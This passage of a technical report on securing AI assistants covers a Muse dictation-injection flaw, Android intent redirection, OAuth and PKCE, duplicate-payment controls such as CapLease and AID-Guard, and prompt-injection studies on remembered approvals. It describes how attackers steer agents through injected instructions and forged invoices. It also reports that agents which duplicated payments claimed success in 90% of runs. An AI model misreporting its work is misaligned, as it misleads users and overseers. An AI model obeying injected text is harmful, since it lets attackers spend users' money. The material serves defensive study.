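David Singleton of Meta Superintelligence Labs announced a hotfix shortly after midnight on 22 September, within a day of the disclosure. It removed the setting from the versions Meta ships to users, and Wardle confirmed the same day that it worked. Singleton called the flaw "a local privilege escalation attack, not a remote exploit", and considered the practical risk "quite low" because the attack required malicious code already running under the user's account (quoted in Qureshi, 2026, *Muse Mac App Security Flaw Allows Hackers to Exploit the AI Agent*).

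Singleton was right that the flaw alone could not compromise a clean Mac over the internet. Whether the risk was low depends on how easily attackers get their code onto Macs, and Wardle noted that a common scam tricks people into running a harmful command themselves. The flaw also increased the damage such code could do. Malware on a Mac could not normally locate the user's phone, for example. Arntz (2026), in *Meta’s Muse AI assistant has a zero-day*, notes that ordinary data-stealing malware has to find passwords, documents and chat histories one by one, whereas an assistant puts access to many services behind one login.

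Meta's rewards for other flaws follow similar logic to Singleton's reply. eWEEK reports that Meta paid $1,000 for a flaw exploitable by an attacker with access to a Mac, but $50,000 for one exploitable by a malicious Android app. The comparison is rough because the flaws differ in other ways, but security engineers have traditionally assumed that there is little left to protect once hostile code runs under a computer user's account. That assumption no longer fits a program that can also reach the user's phone and online accounts.

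Columbus notes that Muse's cloud protections remained intact. The attacker didn't need to break them, because someone who can give the agent orders as its user doesn't need to read the passwords that Meta hides from the agent.

### The control that would have broken the chain

Wardle saw at least two design errors, according to Punto Informatico's *Vulnerabilità 0-day trasforma Meta Muse in una backdoor*. The app let other programs change undocumented settings, and it processed dictation in the cloud although recent Macs can do this locally. Wardle considered the second more serious. The table compares five possible controls, assuming for each that the app had used no other and that a hostile program was already running on the Mac.

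| Control | Attacker hears the user's commands | Attacker can return a false transcript | Attacker gains control of the account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted connection | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Separate token that works only for transcription | Yes | Yes | Not with the token |
| Holder-bound account token | Yes | Yes | Only if the hostile program can also use the app's key |
| Server address fixed in the app | No | No | Not by this route |
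| Dictation processed on the Mac | No | No | Not by this route |

Encryption alone does not help because it confirms only that the app has reached the server it tried to contact, which the attacker chose. A holder-bound token would have given much better protection. Under DPoP, for example, each proof contains the address of the request, so Meta's servers would reject a proof created for the attacker's server.

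But neither kind of improved token would protect the transcript. The assistant treats the text returned by the transcription server as the user's command, and Punto Informatico reports that the flaw also allowed malicious instructions to reach Muse this way. If the user said "pay the plumber 40 euros", the attacker's server could return a sentence naming someone else. Rules that accept a payee because the user named it would then accept the attacker's choice. An approval screen drawn outside the assistant would still show the wrong payee to the user.

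The best single control is a fixed server address, which Meta's hotfix introduced. Developers need to switch servers while testing, but they can do so in versions they never ship. An address inside the app's signed code is harder to change than a setting, because altering the code breaks the signature. Processing dictation on the Mac would protect the user's speech just as well, but the app would still need a fixed address for the commands and token it sends to Muse, which runs in Meta's cloud.

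A separate token limited to transcription would be an easy second layer of defence to add. The transcription service does not need a credential that controls the whole account, and a limited token would reduce the harm from a similar mistake elsewhere in the app. None of these measures makes an infected Mac safe, since the malware may reach the account another way.

### When one app passes on another app's request

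On phones, the sandbox stops an ordinary app from changing another app's settings, but apps can still send each other requests, called intents on Android. An intent may name the component that should handle it, or describe an action and let Android find a suitable app. Developers mark some components of an app as exported, which lets other apps call them, and keep the rest private.

In an intent redirection attack, a hostile app sends another app's exported component a request that contains a second request. If the component passes on the second request without checking it, Android treats it as coming from the component's own app and may let it reach that app's private components. For example, once the user logs in, a banking app's exported login screen might open whichever page the caller requested. A hostile app could use the login screen to open a private page that it could not open directly,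 which would make the banking app a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler.

Such a flaw can spread widely through shared code. Microsoft (2026) found one in EngageSDK, a package of ready-made code that many Android developers build into their apps. The flaw let other apps on the same phone get around the sandbox and reach private data. It exposed over 30 million installations of cryptocurrency wallets, though this figure doesn't measure how many attackers exploited. The apps that Microsoft found using vulnerable versions are no longer on Google Play.

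Redirection also makes other flaws more useful to an attacker. Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) Samsung Galaxy S25 Samsung Members Open Redirect Security Bypass Vulnerability* (2026) describes a Samsung app that an attacker could force to open a malicious website. The attacker could combine this with other flaws to start exported screens in other apps. Samsung has fixed the redirect flaw.

The $50,000 flaw in Muse's Android app is of the same kind. The app accepted a destination from another app and opened it with Muse's own privileges, so a malicious app could make Muse load the attacker's page in a privileged web view, a browser window inside the app.

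The safest defence is to keep components private unless other apps need them. An exported component should refuse requests that contain further requests, or check the destinations of those further requests against a short list of approved ones. An app sending sensitive data should name the exact recipient instead of letting Android choose. Android also lets an app give another app a prepared request to send later under the first app's identity. If the first app leaves the destination open, the other app may be able to fill it in, so developers should normally make these requests unchangeable. Android 16, released in 2025, added default protection against common forms of intent redirection, but many phones run older versions.

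A phone assistant needs particular care because it may have the privileged permission to call functions in other apps. If text in an email determines which app or function the assistant calls, Android's permission check will still allow the call, because the assistant has permission to make it. The assistant should choose the app and function using the user's request and the system's index of functions, and use the email only to fill in details such as the amount.

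### Logins that return to the wrong app

To connect to a user's bank account, the assistant usually opens the bank's login page in a browser, where the user signs in and approves the connection. The bank then sends the browser to a return address, or callback, with a short-lived authorisation code attached. The assistant exchanges this code at the bank's server for an access token. An attacker who intercepts the code may be able to exchange it first.

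Some apps receive the code through a callback with a private prefix instead of an ordinary web address. Nobody controls who may register such a prefix, so a hostile app can claim the same one as the assistant, and the phone may deliver the code to the hostile app.

Verified app links solve most of this problem. The assistant's developer uses an ordinary web address as the callback and publishes a file on that website identifying the genuine app by its signing certificate. Android checks the file before letting the app open the link, so a hostile app cannot claim the address unless its developer controls the website. Apple has a similar system. RFC 8252, the internet standard on OAuth for apps installed on a device, recommends these links where they are available. It also forbids apps from showing the login page in their own embedded browser window, where they could read the user's password.

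The bank's server also has to check the callback. The assistant's developer registers the permitted address in advance, and the server should compare each requested callback with it character by character. With a looser check, such as accepting any address on the right website, the server can send the code to a page that forwards it elsewhere. RFC 9700, the 2025 standard on OAuth security, requires exact matching, except that the port number may vary for apps that receive the callback on the user's own device.

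Proof Key for Code Exchange (PKCE) protects a code that has gone astray anyway. Before the login, the assistant generates a random secret v and computes

c = H(v)

where H is SHA-256. It sends c to the bank at the start of the login and keeps v to itself. When it later exchanges the code for a token, it must also send v. The bank hashes v and issues the token only if the result equals c. A hostile app that has intercepted the code cannot complete the exchange, because it doesn't know v and cannot work it out from c.

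PKCE also prevents an attack in which a criminal inserts the code from their own login into the assistant's login. Without PKCE, the assistant would connect to the criminal's account while the user believed it had connected to theirs. If it were a storage account, any documents the assistant saved there would go to the criminal. With PKCE, the assistant can't exchange the criminal's code for access because that code is tied to a different secret.

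But PKCE proves only that the same program started and finished the login. A hostile app can start its own login under the assistant's name, generate its own secret and ask the user to approve the connection. Verified links help because the phone delivers the code to the genuine assistant, not the impostor. An app that is allowed to log in should therefore use both PKCE and verified links.

These protections apply only if the user connects the account through OAuth. Columbus points out that people can also give Muse an API key, a password-like string that grants access to a service's functions. Using a key involves no callback to verify or authorization code to protect, and the key works for any program that obtains it.

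## Making an approval work only once

A repeated order matches the action record exactly, so the bank can stop a second payment to the plumber only by keeping track of the payments already made under each approval. The information it must keep depends on how the order came to be repeated.

| Cause of the repeat | Control | What the control misses |
|---|---|---|
| A thief uses a copied token | Holder-bound token | Repeats sent by the assistant itself |
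| The same order reaches the bank twice | Single-use token or nonce | A new order with a new token |
| The assistant makes a new request for the same payment | Record of the approval, kept on a server | Repeats that occur after the order has left for a bank that cannot recognise them |

### Stolen tokens

An assistant has to show its token to every service it uses, so a compromised service can copy the token and present it elsewhere. Tokens have also leaked through software bugs such as Heartbleed. Restricting each token to one service would limit the damage, but Fett and colleagues report that this has proved too cumbersome for many deployments.

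DPoP, Fett and colleagues' standard for holder-bound tokens, makes a copied token useless on its own, because each request also needs a newly signed proof. But a thief might copy the proof along with the token, and could attach both to an order for a different amount. The standard therefore requires servers to accept a proof only for a limited time, preferably seconds or minutes. A server can also store each proof's unique identifier for that period and refuse any proof whose identifier is already stored. Fett and colleagues consider this very strong protection when strictly enforced, but they don't require it, because several servers behind one address may not share a record of used identifiers.

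Servers can also require each proof to include a recent, unpredictable value, so that nobody can prepare proofs in advance. The standard gives the example of a bank employee who would otherwise make future-dated proofs and use them on another machine to get around the bank's audit controls.

None of these measures stops the genuine assistant from paying twice. Fett and colleagues recommend a new proof for every retry, and the identifier is tied to the proof rather than the payment. A second order for the plumber's 40 euros would therefore arrive with a valid proof that the bank has never seen.

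### Two copies of the same order

A single-use token or a nonce in the order lets the bank recognise a second copy of the order. *CapSeal* (2026), a design that lets agents use credentials without seeing them, puts a nonce, a timestamp and an increasing sequence number in each request. It also makes the agent's access valid in only one session.

The bank also has to record each use correctly. Suppose a network fault delivers the 40-euro order to two of the bank's servers at almost the same moment. If both servers check that the token is unused before either marks it as used, both will pay.

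| Time | Server A | Server B | Token record afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | Reads "unused" | | Unused |
| 1 ms | | Reads "unused" | Unused |
| 2 ms | Marks the token as used | | Used |
| 3 ms | | Marks the token as used | Used |
| 4 ms | Pays 40 euros | | Used |
| 5 ms | | Pays 40 euros | Used |

The plumber receives 80 euros, although both servers followed the rule. This is another check-to-use gap, because server B acted on a reading that was already out of date. A faster database would shorten the gap, but an attacker who sends many copies at once could still get two accepted.

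The remedy is an operation called compare-and-swap, which combines the check and the change in one indivisible step:

if state = unused, set state to used and report success; otherwise report failure

When both servers attempt this, the database completes one attempt before it starts the other. The second attempt fails, and the server that made it refuses the order, so the plumber receives 40 euros whichever server goes first. This works only if both servers use the same record, because with separate copies both attempts would succeed.

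The server can still crash between marking the token as used and paying the plumber. If it marks the token first, the plumber gets nothing and the token can't be used again. If it pays first, the token still looks unused and could authorise a second payment. A bank that keeps the token record and the account in one database can change both in a single transaction, so that a crash undoes both changes or neither. An assistant's own server cannot do this, because the account is on the bank's system.

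### A new request for the same payment

Single-use tokens don't prevent an approval from being used twice if the component that issues them will issue another one for the same approval. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, give the example of a user who confirms one transfer of 500 dollars. The issuer creates a single-use token and the transfer succeeds, but the reply gets lost, so the agent asks again. The issuer has recorded only that the first token was used, so it creates a new one, and the transfer goes through a second time even though each token was used only once. Xu and colleagues call this semantic replay.

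In one study of how readily agents repeat requests, agents from three model families were given 282 high-risk actions, each with an uncertain outcome. The agent made an equivalent request again in 39.8% of 10,152 runs. The rate was 58% after a lost reply, 46% after a timeout, 31% after an ambiguous result and 24% after a restart or a handover to another agent. Agents therefore commonly repeat requests when the outcome is uncertain, and designs have to account for this. The figures don't measure how often agents repeat payments in ordinary use, because every run involved an uncertain outcome.

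CapLease, the system that Xu and colleagues propose, keeps a lasting record of the approval instead of the token. It defines an approval as

α = (σ, e, b)

Here σ identifies the user, the operation, all its arguments and its target, e is the user's confirmation, and b is the number of times the action may happen. For the plumber's payment, b is 1. The ledger allows only one record for each combination of σ and e. If the assistant asks again, the ledger returns the existing record and does not permit another payment. If the user later wants to pay the plumber another 40 euros, a new confirmation creates a new record.

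An assistant may word a repeated request differently, for example by naming a saved payee the first time and giving the account number the next. CapLease therefore converts each request to a standard form, using rules written for each tool, before it compares them. On 324 pairs of equivalent requests, these rules reduced the share that CapLease failed to match from 13.9% to 0.9%. They did not wrongly match any of 324 pairs of requests with different effects. CapLease also checks that the confirmation belongs to the exact action, so a repeated request that it fails to match should lead to a new confirmation prompt, not a second payment without one. But a user who believes the first payment failed may well accept the prompt.

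Each permitted use passes through three states:

issued → prepared → committed

CapLease moves the record from issued to prepared with a compare-and-swap before it contacts the bank, then to committed when the bank returns a matching receipt. If the system crashes in between, the prepared state shows that a payment may be under way, and CapLease resumes that payment instead of starting another.

In the tests, eight processes tried to use the same approval at once for each of the 282 actions, and no approval worked twice. Xu and colleagues also killed and restarted processes in 12,000 runs, which caused no duplicates as long as the receiving service recognised repeated orders. The three steps took 0.92 milliseconds on average.

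The baseline, whose tokens carry no record of the approval, did much worse. Its issuer created a new token for each of the 4,036 repeated requests, which follows directly from its design. The result for SUDP is more telling, because this published protocol ties each single-use grant to an exact operation and still issued a new grant every time. A version of CapLease that keeps the details on the server and gives the agent only a reference was as safe as the original. A bank could therefore get this protection by keeping the right records, without adopting a new kind of token.

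CapLease depends on those records being right. If a repeated confirmation prompt produces a new identifier for the same decision, one approval counts as two. The ledger also cannot control what the bank does with an order once the bank has received it. Duplicates occurred when Xu and colleagues used a receiving service that didn't recognise repeats.

### When the bank's reply gets lost

If the bank's reply never reaches the phone, the assistant can't tell whether the payment went through. Sending the order again could pay the invoice twice, but giving up could leave it unpaid.

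In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) tested how nine recent models handle this kind of uncertainty. The agents worked with six simulated services, including billing and email, while the test system dropped replies, delayed requests or delivered them twice. The system compared each agent's behaviour with a record of what had actually happened.

The obvious precaution is to check the bank's list of payments before retrying. The six strongest models usually did something similar, and they duplicated an action in only 0.5% of runs where a timeout followed a successful action. This doesn't contradict the much higher rate Xu and colleagues found, because they counted repeated requests, whereas Li counted repeated effects. Li's agents could also usually check what had happened, and they were told to do everything exactly once. Without that instruction, duplicates became more common, especially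 among weaker models.

Software around the model can repeat an action even when the model avoids doing so. Many programs automatically resend a request after a timeout, before reporting the problem to the model. When Li added such retries, the share of runs in which everything happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%.

Checking for the payment before resending the order also fails if the original order is still on its way. Suppose the assistant sends the order at 14:00 and it gets stuck in a queue. At 14:01 the assistant finds no payment in the bank's list and sends the order again. The bank executes the new order at once and the original at 14:02. In Li's tests, the strongest models caused duplicates in 56% of runs with a delayed request.

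Li proves that checking alone cannot solve this problem if the service doesn't recognise repeats. Consider an assistant that always gets a lost payment through within a time T after the timeout. Let λ be the time before a completed payment appears in the bank's list, and δ the time after the timeout at which a delayed order takes effect. The assistant will always pay twice if

δ > T + λ

Until the delayed payment appears in the list, the assistant cannot tell whether the order was delayed or lost, so it sends another. A more capable model could not tell either, because the information it needs does not exist yet.

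Waiting helps only if the bank guarantees a maximum delay. When every delayed request in Li's tests took 90 seconds, an assumed limit of two minutes reduced duplicates to 1%. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, an assumed limit of one hour still left duplicates in 16% of runs, and the average task took almost 50 minutes.

A check that can miss a pending payment may be worse than no check. The strongest models duplicated 13% of actions when they could not look up the result and about 30% when they could. Without a lookup, they usually asked a human operator, who could find out what had happened. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol also asked the operator less often when a protective layer announced that it would check before any retry, and the model's duplication rate after delayed requests rose from 50% to 71%.

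The user can't rely on the assistant's report either. In 90% of the runs that produced a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task.

### Idempotency keys

The standard remedy for a lost reply is an idempotency key, a unique label that the sender attaches to a request and repeats on every retry. According to Stripe's *Idempotent requests*, the first version of the payment company's interface saves the result of the first request with a given key and returns that result to any later request with the same key, without repeating the action. If the details of the later request differ, it returns an error.

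This also works when the original order is delayed and arrives after the retry, because the bank executes the retry and treats the original as the repeat. A nonce alone would also prevent a second payment, but the bank would refuse the retry, and the assistant might still not know whether the plumber had been paid. With an idempotency key, the bank answers the retry by resending the lost reply.

The duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4% when Li's simulated services accepted keys for every action that could cause a duplicate. The agents attached keys in 98% of runs without extra software. After a delayed request, none of the 432 retries that reused the original key caused a duplicate. Both retries that used a new key caused one, as did 68% of the 56 retries whose original request had no key.

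A model should therefore not be responsible for choosing the key. Software outside the model should create one for each approval, store it before the first attempt and attach it to every retry. CapLease does this by computing

k = H(record identifier, use number, tool)

The inputs stay the same after a crash, so the key does too.

An idempotency key prevents a duplicate payment only while the payment provider stores it. Stripe can delete keys after 24 hours, and it treats a request that reuses a deleted key as new. Lead Bank keeps keys for 48 hours, while Chargebee's *Idempotent requests* gives a window of 30 minutes. Under any of these rules, a phone that loses its connection on Friday evening and retries on Monday could make the same payment twice. The authority to pay should therefore expire before the key does. Once that authority has expired, the assistant should check whether the payment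 went through before anyone authorises another.

Not every bank accepts idempotency keys for every action. Open Banking, the British specification for bank interfaces, uses them "sparingly" because they are difficult to implement consistently. It requires them only for certain requests, and its preferred alternative is to let payment apps resend a failed request. *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field*, by Jena, Dalal and Tishkin, proposes a common format for keys on the web, but it is still a draft, last updated in October 2026. Anyone judging an assistant therefore has to check the rules of each service it uses.

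An assistant that taps through a banking app cannot attach a key. If the screen freezes after the assistant presses the confirm button, it should not press again, because in some apps that may create a second payment.

### Replacing a payment that might still go through

Retrying with the same key is the simplest remedy while both the key and the authority are valid. If either has expired, or if someone has cancelled the original order, the payment needs a replacement order with new authority and usually a new key. The bank then has no reason to connect the two orders. If the original has key A and the replacement has key B, each key prevents repeats of its own order, but the bank will execute both orders and the plumber will receive 80 euros.

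Sending a replacement is safe only when there is proof that the original has had no effect and a guarantee that it cannot have one later. Without the guarantee, a delayed order could still go through after the bank has correctly reported that no payment exists. Blocking the original without checking its status isn't enough either, because the bank may already have paid.

Tong and colleagues designed AID-Guard around this problem. Besides rechecking an approved request at commit to prevent changes, it reserves one use of the user's approval and tracks that reservation until the outcome is certain. The plumber's payment would go through the following steps.

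1. Trusted software evaluates the assistant's proposal. At the first checkpoint, AID-Guard ties the result to one transaction and to the current session. The assistant still has no authority to pay.
2. At the second checkpoint, AID-Guard uses up the user's confirmation, reserves the one permitted payment and issues holder-bound authority. These changes happen together, so repeating the step returns the same authority and doesn't create more.
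3. At the third checkpoint, the component that holds the bank credentials claims the authority with a compare-and-swap. The reservation is now "in flight".
4. At commit, AID-Guard submits the exact request it has stored, and the bank makes the payment only if any relevant facts, such as a version number, are still as the user approved them.
5. If the bank reports that it has paid, AID-Guard closes the transaction.
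6. If no reply arrives, AID-Guard asks the bank for the result. Until it has a definite answer, it keeps the reservation in place as if the money might have gone, and allows no replacement.
7. If the bank can prove that the payment had no effect, AID-Guard records a block on late delivery of the original order. It then either releases the reservation or transfers it to a single replacement.

Each checkpoint repeats the relevant checks because conditions can change between stages. A replacement order must be for the same payment and takes over the original's reservation, so the two orders can produce at most one payment between them, even though they have different keys.

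### How AID-Guard performed in recovery tests

Tong and colleagues first tested AID-Guard with a simulated service they built. Each of the 13 live tests changed one element, such as the request, the holder's proof or the stored credentials. AID-Guard rejected 11 of the changes before they took effect. The other two altered the evidence after a legitimate action, and the verification software detected both. In one of the rejected cases, the reservation stayed in flight until recovery, which is safe but would temporarily prevent the user from paying.

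The researchers then ran 210 trials in Stripe's test mode, which moves no real money. The trials covered normal payments, repeated and conflicting requests, duplicate deliveries, transfers to a replacement, status lookups and attempts without authentication. All ended as predicted. Stripe's records showed exactly one payment object in every trial that should have created one, and none in the 30 trials without authentication.

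The recovery tests covered orders that already existed at the service. In 30 trials with Stripe, the researchers cancelled an order, confirmed that Stripe rejected a late attempt to complete it, and then completed one replacement. They ran ten similar trials with Resend, an email service. None of the 40 trials produced a duplicate.

In another 30 trials, the researchers sent Stripe a confirmation and a cancellation of the same payment simultaneously. The cancellation took effect every time, and Stripe charged nothing. In ten more trials, they crashed the local system after Stripe had cancelled the original payment but before the system had recorded the block. After restarting, the system did not authorise a replacement payment until it had checked the cancellation with Stripe.

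These results are encouraging because they involve services that the researchers didn't control. But 30 races without an error are statistically consistent with a failure rate of almost 10%. The cancellation also won every race, so the results don't show what happens when a confirmation narrowly wins. Tong and colleagues tested successful payments separately, without a competing cancellation.

The recovery trials with Stripe and Resend also covered only part of the protocol, testing whether the services would permanently cancel an order and complete one replacement. Other tests covered the transfer of AID-Guard's reservation. The evidence is therefore stronger for the individual parts than for a complete recovery from a lost bank payment.

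When Tong and colleagues removed AID-Guard's recheck at commit, altered requests took effect. Removing single-use authority or the recorded block caused no extra effects, because the service's own keys and cancellation rules still prevented them. Tong and colleagues caution that this does not make the two controls unnecessary, but their tests cannot show how much either control adds when a service already has strong protections.

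### What AID-Guard requires

The guarantee applies only if the computer running AID-Guard is trustworthy, because an attacker who controls its gateway, its database or the component that holds the bank credentials can defeat it. Every route to the bank, including the banking app's screen, must also pass through AID-Guard, and the operator must supply a complete list of those routes. With these conditions met, AID-Guard withstood a fully compromised planner in separate tests, although its strictest setting also blocked many legitimate tasks.

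The bank has to support recovery as well. To replace an order safely, AID-Guard needs the bank to provide four things:

- a fixed identity for the original order, tied to its exact contents
- a way to cancel the order permanently, so that the bank refuses it if it arrives later
- a reliable answer to whether the bank executed or cancelled the order
- a record of that answer for as long as recovery might take

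Cancelling a retry on the phone does not meet the second condition, because the phone may already have sent the order. Resend says in its documentation that it keeps idempotency keys for 24 hours, so the block on a cancelled email is reliable only for that long.

If a bank doesn't offer these functions, AID-Guard can still submit the payment, but it cannot recover automatically from a lost reply. It marks the outcome as uncertain and blocks any retry or replacement until an authorised person or a procedure specific to that bank resolves it. The plumber may have to wait while someone contacts the bank. That delay is tolerable for a 40-euro invoice, but a business that makes thousands of payments a day would need a bank that can report the outcome of a payment automatically.

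## Ending approvals when their task ends

A single-use approval ends with the payment it permits. But many assistants offer to remember an approval so that the user doesn't have to confirm every similar action. A remembered approval becomes stale authority if it still works after the reason for it no longer applies.

Suppose the user confirms the plumber's 40 euros and also accepts an offer to "always allow payments to this plumber". The user is thinking of one repair and a modest bill, but the system may store only the action and the payee's name. A year later, someone may have replaced the account number behind that name, or the assistant may find a forged invoice for 4,000 euros in the plumber's name while tidying the inbox at the user's request. The stored permission covers both payments, so the assistant can make either without asking. Checking a digest doesn't help, because the user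 never approved these particular payments and there is no action record to compare them with.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) points out that a token can remain unexpired after its task is complete. If a reusable permission lasts a week and the bank pays within seconds, the permission stays usable for almost a week after the payment. A much shorter limit could run out in the middle of a slow task. Ending the permission when the task ends is better, with the expiry time kept as a backstop.

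### What coding agents remember

The most detailed evidence on remembered approvals comes from coding agents, which write software and run commands on a developer's computer. *When Consent Outlives Context* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines the approval rules of eight such products. Goose, Gemini CLI, Codex and OpenCode store approvals as rules that can allow later actions. Of the other four, Cline and Continue rely on general settings, OpenHands keeps an approval only for the current conversation, and Aider remembers only refusals.

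The researchers then measured how quickly reusable permission built up in the first four products during ordinary programming tasks. They calculated what share of later actions normally needing the user's approval would now go ahead without it.

| Product | What a stored approval covers | Later actions that no longer need approval |
|---|---|---|
| Goose | Any use of the same tool | 100% after one task |
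| Gemini CLI | Any command that runs the same program | 12% after one task, 44% after two, 84% after 64 |
| Codex | Any command that begins the same way | 12% after 64 tasks |
| OpenCode | The exact command, within one project | 11% after 64 tasks |

Goose shows the user a specific request, but the rule it stores names only the tool, so a single approval can remove every later prompt for that tool. Stored approvals in Codex and OpenCode had a similar reach, even though OpenCode's rule is stricter as written. How far a stored approval reaches also depends on how repetitive the user's work is.

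Even a fairly narrow rule can leave out most of what the user had in mind when approving an action. Codex's rule doesn't record the task, the project or the reason for the approval, and it stays in force when the user moves to another project. Zhang and colleagues reported this problem to the vendor before publication.

### How much remembered approvals help an attacker

The researchers measured the effect on attacks using 508 cases from AgentDojo, in which malicious instructions appear in the data that an agent reads while using simulated banking, messaging, travel and office tools. They ran each case on six model families. The agent had only the permissions its current task required in one condition, and also held approvals from up to 64 earlier tasks in the other. These approvals were chosen in advance, without regard to whether they would help the attack.

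An attack succeeds only if the model attempts the harmful action, the permission system lets it through without a prompt, and the action then has the intended effect:

P(success) = P(attempt) × P(no prompt | attempt) × P(effect | no prompt)

For Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite after 64 earlier tasks, this gives 0.476 × 0.995 × 0.741, or about 0.351. Without the earlier approvals, the middle term was zero and no attack succeeded, so remembered approvals raised the success rate by 35.1 percentage points, the largest increase in the study. The rise was 27.9 points for GPT-4.1, 23.5 for Qwen3-14B and 11.4 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

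As approvals built up, the permission system let through a larger share of harmful attempts, reaching at least 98% for each model by the end. The models did not become more willing to do harm, and Gemini attempted the harmful action less often, with its rate falling from 90% of cases to 48%.

The rise was only 0.4 points for Llama-3.3-70B and zero for Claude Sonnet 5, because they attempted the harmful action in just 2.6% and 0.2% of cases. The permission system would have stopped none of those attempts, so an assistant's maker who relies on a resistant model could lose that protection by switching to another model.

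These figures probably overstate how much asking again would help in practice. The test blocked every action that needed a new approval, as if the user always refused. A real user would approve some of the harmful requests, so some attacks would succeed even if the assistant remembered no earlier approvals.

Zhang and colleagues also tested Codex, Gemini CLI and Goose, each with its own approval system, on 55 cases in which the approved action stayed the same but something it relied on had changed. They repeated each case five times with and without earlier approvals. Remembered approvals raised attack success by 24.9 points on average. The effect was largest for Goose, which has the broadest rules, and small for Codex. Goose and Codex ran the same model, so the model does not explain the difference.

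The live figure does not measure how often such attacks would work in ordinary use. The researchers started with 133 candidates and kept only those in which they had confirmed that the changed circumstances could produce the effect, which was a harmless marker file.

All three live products are coding agents, and the simulated tests used approval rules modelled on coding agents. The study didn't test any phone assistants, but it is reasonable to infer that the results apply to them, because phone permissions also tend to cover a whole type of action and persist between tasks. The size of the effect on phones is unknown, and a phone assistant that asks before every purchase, regardless of any approvals it remembers, would be less exposed.

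### Why narrower rules still leave a remainder

The study's most useful result for a designer is its comparison of rules for reusing approvals, which tested each rule on the same attacks and the same 64 earlier tasks. The researchers compared three ways of matching new actions to old approvals and two designs that set new permissions for each task. In one, from *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes a policy for the current request. In the other, PAuth, proposed in *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), the receiving service works out which actions the request implies.

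The table shows what each rule would later allow if the user had approved one email to the plumber. The success rates are for the four models that were clearly affected by remembered approvals.

| Rule | What the old approval covers in a later task | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Tool-level | Any email to anyone | 11.4% to 35.1% |
| Scope-level | Any email to an address at the plumber's company | 1.6% to 11.6% |
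| Exact-resource | Any email to the plumber's address | 1.2% to 3.9% |
| Progent | Nothing, unless the new task's policy allows it | 0% to 0.9% |
| PAuth's task rule | Nothing, unless the new task requires it | 0% |
| No reuse | Nothing | 0% |

Matching approvals to the exact resource instead of the tool removed between 84% and 93% of the successful attacks, depending on the model. The change is simple because the system only has to store the recipient along with the action. Makers of phone assistants have no good reason to remember approvals for payments or messages at the tool level.

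Some attacks still succeeded under exact matching because the rule checks the action and the recipient but not the rest of the request. An approval for a short note to the plumber also covers an email to the same address with the user's bank statements attached. Adding the content or the amount to the rule would make it narrower but would still not record why the user agreed. A second payment of 40 euros to the plumber could be owed for another repair or prompted by a forged email, and the two payment orders could be identical apart from an invoice number, which a forger can make up.

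PAuth blocked every harmful action, but the test design guaranteed that result. Zhang and colleagues implemented only PAuth's rule that permissions come from the current task, and the harmful action in every test case lay outside that task. They also ran Progent without the policy updates it normally makes during a task. The comparison is good evidence that reusing permissions across tasks causes the problem, but weak evidence of how the two complete systems would perform.

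### How Progent writes a policy for each task

Like AgentSentry, Progent gives each task its own policy and refuses any call that no rule allows. But a language model writes Progent's rules from the user's request and a list of the available tools, and the rules cover each call's arguments as well as the tool. The initial policy for paying the plumber might permit only a search for the invoice.

The assistant may need more once it has read the invoice, so the language model can propose a new policy. This is risky, because the model has now seen text that an attacker may have written. Progent therefore uses a solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, to compare the calls that the two policies allow. If A(P) is the set of calls that the old policy allows and A(P′) the set for the new one, the change takes effect automatically only if

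A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

The new policy can remove permissions freely, but adding one requires approval. A malicious email might lead the model to propose a rule that allows sending out the user's inbox, but the solver would detect the added permission. In AgentDojo tests, only 6% of updates added permissions, so a person would have few to review.

Shi and colleagues report that Progent reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0% in a setting that imitated a careless user by automatically approving every addition to the policy. The initial policy alone reduced it to 2.5%, and careful human review of all additions reduced it to zero. On another benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining failures there involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools.

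Automatic narrowing is risky for payments. Suppose the initial policy allows one transfer of 40 euros to any account, because the request didn't include the account number. If the assistant then reads a forged invoice, Progent could narrow the policy to the criminal's account without asking anyone, since a narrower policy never needs approval. A payment policy should therefore start with no permitted payee, so that adding one widens the policy and requires approval. Shi and colleagues also acknowledge that, more broadly, Progent can't stop attacks that stay within what the task needs.

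Progent also doesn't work for assistants that tap on a screen, because its rules apply to named tools and their arguments. On a phone, it would suit actions taken through app functions and connected accounts.

### How PAuth lets the bank work out the payment

In PAuth, the services that receive an assistant's calls check them. Suppose a user asks an assistant to check whether a Citi credit card balance is over $1,000 and, if so, to pay a quarter of it from a Chase bank account. The user signs the text of the request, and both banks receive it. At each bank, a language model translates the text into a short program, and ordinary code uses that program to work out which call the bank should expect. Chase would expect a call to pay Citi a quarter of the balance that Citi reports.

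The assistant then asks Citi for the balance. Citi reports a balance of 1,200 dollars in a signed envelope, a record that ties the figure to its source so the assistant can't make up another. Chase checks the envelope, does the calculation and accepts a payment of 300 dollars to Citi. If the assistant tries to pay 301 dollars or pay anyone else, Chase asks the user. An ordinary OAuth permission to make transfers would have allowed all these payments.

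Under PAuth, the assistant's authority comes from the request, so a later task should have none left to reuse. Sharma and colleagues rely on the services to stop an assistant from repeating an accepted call in a different session, so a bank that adopted PAuth would still need single-use controls against replay.

In tests with 100 fully specified tasks, PAuth let every task proceed without a prompt and stopped all 634 calls that departed from the tasks. When the tasks kept their original wording, 29 led to a prompt because the request omitted a detail or referred to something, such as a file, that the service couldn't read in advance.

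A request to "pay the plumber's invoice" would also lead to a prompt, because the bank can't work out an account number that appears only in an email. The assistant could instead add the number to the request and highlight it, and the user would confirm and sign the new text. A forged invoice would still succeed if the user accepted the wrong number. PAuth helps most with tasks that have many steps, where the user approves one request instead of a series of intermediate figures. Of the 100 tasks, 44 needed at least three calls.

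Running the language model cost an average of 0.2 to 3.8 cents per task, depending on the model, and each service has to pay this separately. Each service also sees the full text of the request, so a bank might learn why the user is making a payment. Adoption may be the greatest obstacle, because every bank and shop would have to change its systems or rely on a trusted intermediary that holds the user's tokens.

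### Closing permissions with the step that needed them

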